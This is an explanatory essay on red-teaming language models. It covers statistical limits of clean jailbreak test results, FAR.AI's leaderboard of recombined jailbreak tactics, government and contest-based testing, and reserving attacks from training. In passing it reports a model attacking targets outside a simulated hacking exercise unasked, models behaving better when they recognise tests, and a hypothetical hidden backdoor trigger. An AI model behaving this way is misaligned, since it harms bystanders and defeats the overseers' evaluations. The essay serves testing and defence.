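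## What safety testers should do with automated attackers

An attack generator may send thousands of attacks to a new model and find no failures. The developer then has to decide what that result shows and who else should attack the model before release.

### What a clean result rules out

If each test has the same chance p of producing a failure, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. When all the tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 tests with no failures give a bound of about 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but if the product receives 100 million similar requests, a 0.1% bound allows for 100,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in those 100 million requests would take about 300 million tests with no failures.

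The calculation holds only if the tests are independent and the judge catches every failure. If the 3,000 attacks are 100 tactics in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a tactic succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. If the tests are independent but the judge misses a quarter of real failures, 3,000 tests count as only about 2,250, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.13%.

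The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones the generator writes. If 1% of real attacks are of a kind it never produces, all of those could succeed, which would bring the overall failure rate to about 1.1%. Attackers don't choose inputs at random either. Someone who finds an attack that works can repeat it and post it online, so a failure that random testing would almost never find can soon become common.

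Some failures may be impossible for any generator to find. In a 2022 interview, Ethan Perez, first author of the Gopher study, imagined a model with a simple hidden rule to do something catastrophic if its input contains two numbers whose product is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can check a pair instantly, but nobody is known to have found the right one, so no tester could write the input that triggers the rule. Somebody might find the pair years later. Human testers would miss this failure too, so the example is a reason to study a model's internal workings as well as attack it, but not a reason to prefer human attackers.

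A milder version of this problem already affects testing. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, relays OpenAI's warning that its models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes some results a less reliable guide to real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, artificial-looking attacks will make it seem safer than it is.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

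A public test from July 2026 shows how much can remain unknown after a clean result. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity.

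| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. But when none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper bound). The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so around 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

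The judge may also have missed some working jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of the successes that human labelers found. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The miss rate for the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, is unknown because people checked 200 of their replies and found no real jailbreaks.

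The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on the average cost of a random search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were $14,200, an attacker would have a 10% chance of success after spending about $1,500. Cost estimates also depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a cybersecurity jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while the technical report's more detailed estimate is $206. The lower figure is probably the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one allows for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

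Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Even with fixed attacks, the first round of screening took 60,000 attempts per model. The clean results therefore show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist many recombinations of known tricks, but not that they would resist an adaptive attacker like Anvil.

### Dividing the work between people and generators

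A developer that relies on automated testing alone can run the same attacks on every new version and quickly see what has changed. FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks showed that the ten biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but that the new version was no better in the other fields. But the results don't show what the generator misses, and Anvil seems to have missed some strategies that people used.

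Using only people avoids building a dangerous tool, and experts may notice a kind of failure that nobody had told a judge to look for. But it's becoming very slow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at UK AISI, says his team broke one model in about ten minutes, using a public attack the team already knew, and took over seven hours to break another released six months later. At seven hours per jailbreak, a tester working a 40-hour week would find five or six, too few to compare two similar safeguards reliably. His team uses several techniques, so testing purely by hand could take even longer.

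People can also steer a generator by choosing which tactics it combines and which leads it follows. In FAR.AI's experiment, an attack chosen by the expert was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the expert mostly succeeded in the same fields as the random search, and Timm and colleagues concluded that steering exploited known weak points better without finding new ones. The expert had little chance of finding new ones, having to use the same building blocks as the random search and divide the attacks evenly among 23 basic strategies.

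People who start from a generator's results may also miss what it missed. Suppose a generator finds 80% of a system's weaknesses and a team working separately would also find 80%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the weaknesses go unfound. If the team instead starts from the generator's results and finds only a quarter of the weaknesses the generator missed, 15% go unfound. However, a team working separately will spend much of its time rediscovering what the generator has already found.

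Most developers should have most of their experts steer generators while a few attack the model independently. With six experts and three working days, for example, four could steer and two could attack without seeing the generator's attacks or results. If those two find a serious failure that the generator missed, the developer should describe the tactic to the generator and run it again. If the generator now succeeds, it needs a better library or prompt. If it still fails, people should keep testing for that kind of weakness. If the two experts find nothing new in three days, the developer should be only mildly reassured.

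### Testing in 2026

Government testers already combine expertise with automation. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They built a system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In another case, their findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only blocking one attack. The testers had access to classifier scores, design documents and lists of known weaknesses, and were in daily contact with the company's engineers at critical stages.

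Some government tests turn the safeguards off. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the cybersecurity safeguards to find out whether the models could break into a simulated company network by themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which language models simulated the entire setting of a hacking exercise. Without being asked to, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, and it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A search for jailbreaks wouldn't expose this kind of failure.

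Neither test shows how well the public version would resist an attacker. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results from tests without safeguards, which show how much harm a model could do if the safeguards failed, and from tests with them, which show how hard they are to get past. Companies have no general duty to do so in the United States. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the US military's Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that developers set their own safety standards and don't have to publish the results. An executive order of June 2026 directed US agencies to set up a pre-release review, but taking part is voluntary.

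Contests still give developers access to a wide range of human attackers. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the competition was about prompt injections against agents, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent. Gray Swan also runs private contests in which vetted people sometimes attack models without safeguards.

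Good human testers are becoming harder to find. The best contestant in Gray Swan's early contests was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. It makes money from this work, but developers that want an independent human check in two years still have a reason to pay for training now.

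Scale AI divides the work differently, with people writing the attacks and a model judging the replies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test of six models on 1,849 prompts written by people. The worst, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), gave harmful help on 44% of the prompts, while the two best closed models did so on less than 1%. Each prompt was a single message, so the low rates are weak evidence of resistance to a longer conversation. For coding agents, Scale AI recommends having cybersecurity experts examine what the agent built. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

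Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injections, and includes outside evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for two later models, also covers jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injections. According to that card, both models resisted adaptive attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tested.

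Reporting results for several limits on the number of attempts is good practice, because a single high score can be misleading. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect prompt injections in tests that used GPT-Red. If this means that 97.13% of attacks failed, an attacker with 24 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's section headings sort results by type of attack, which doesn't show how much of the testing people did. Developers should state in every system card who or what attacked the model, how many attempts each attacker made and what each could see.

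### Access for outside testers

Outside testers usually have fewer resources than developers. FAR.AI attacked the models through interfaces open to any paying customer. It used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write harmful test requests. Commercial models often refused to rate these requests, so it used three other open-weight models to rate them. An outside tester may therefore have to generate requests with a weaker model than the developer's own, pay for every attempt, and learn only whether an attack got through. If such a tester finds nothing, limited access may be the reason.

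The main argument for sharing strong generators is that outsiders could then check developers' claims. Sharing would also help smaller companies that can't afford to build one. Those companies' safeguards matter to everyone because an attacker who fails on one model can move to another. Davies found that his team needed about 30 minutes to break some providers' latest models and five hours to break others.

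The case for withholding attack generators is also strong, because criminals could use them too. Releasing a generator built to test one company's model could expose another company's users to attacks that its developers haven't seen. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks from Gray Swan's contest also worked on other models.

Developers can give outside testers much of the benefit of an attack generator without handing it over. A tester could submit a target and a list of goals, and the developer could run the attacks and return the full results. OpenAI already limits access to another risky tool in a related way. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds exploitable flaws in software, and the company runs a trusted-access programme for defenders.

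The owner of such a service would still see what its critics were testing, and could give them a weaker version or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. A government institute would be a better host for tests of competing companies' models, if it could keep the generator secure. Reports are easier to share than generators. FAR.AI sent the full details to the developers before publishing its overall findings, and government bodies and established security researchers can ask for the unredacted version.

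### Keeping some attacks out of training

Developers should train their models on the failures that testers find, and then test them with different attacks. If a generator helped train the model, as GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6, new attacks from that generator aren't different enough.

Fixed public tests go out of date. Zou warns that they create "a false sense of security", and the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected had largely stopped working on the strongest models by autumn 2026. FAR.AI's test will face the same problem, because developers have seen the full report and can train against the attacks in it. FAR.AI withheld some attacks from the test and plans to keep updating it.

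A developer learns little about a model's failure rate from a small set of held-back attacks. If the model resists all of 30 independent attacks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 10%. Resisting all of 300 would lower the bound to about 1%. The held-back attacks should come from families that are absent from the training data.

Repeated use also makes a held-back set of attacks less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a safeguard on the same 200 attacks, each version has a true failure rate of 5%, and their results are independent. The version with the lowest measured failure rate will fail on about 2.8% of the attacks on average, just by luck. The developer should choose a version with one set of attacks and measure its failure rate with another.

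A developer that holds attacks back for testing knowingly leaves a weakness in place. For new forum posts, the delay can be short. Each week, the developer can test the current model on the posts, record the result, and only then pass them to the people who train the model and its classifiers. Anyone can use a public jailbreak, so waiting months to fix it just to preserve a test would be irresponsible. Attacks that testers find privately can stay in reserve longer, unless they're severe enough to need fixing at once.

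An outside body should hold some of the reserved attacks so that the developer can't adjust its safeguards to the test. However, an attack stops being secret when the outside body sends it to the developer's servers, which may record it. The developer would have to agree not to train on that traffic, or the outside body would have to replace the attacks after each use. Replacing hundreds of attacks by hand before every release would be impractical, so the outside body would probably need its own attack generator.
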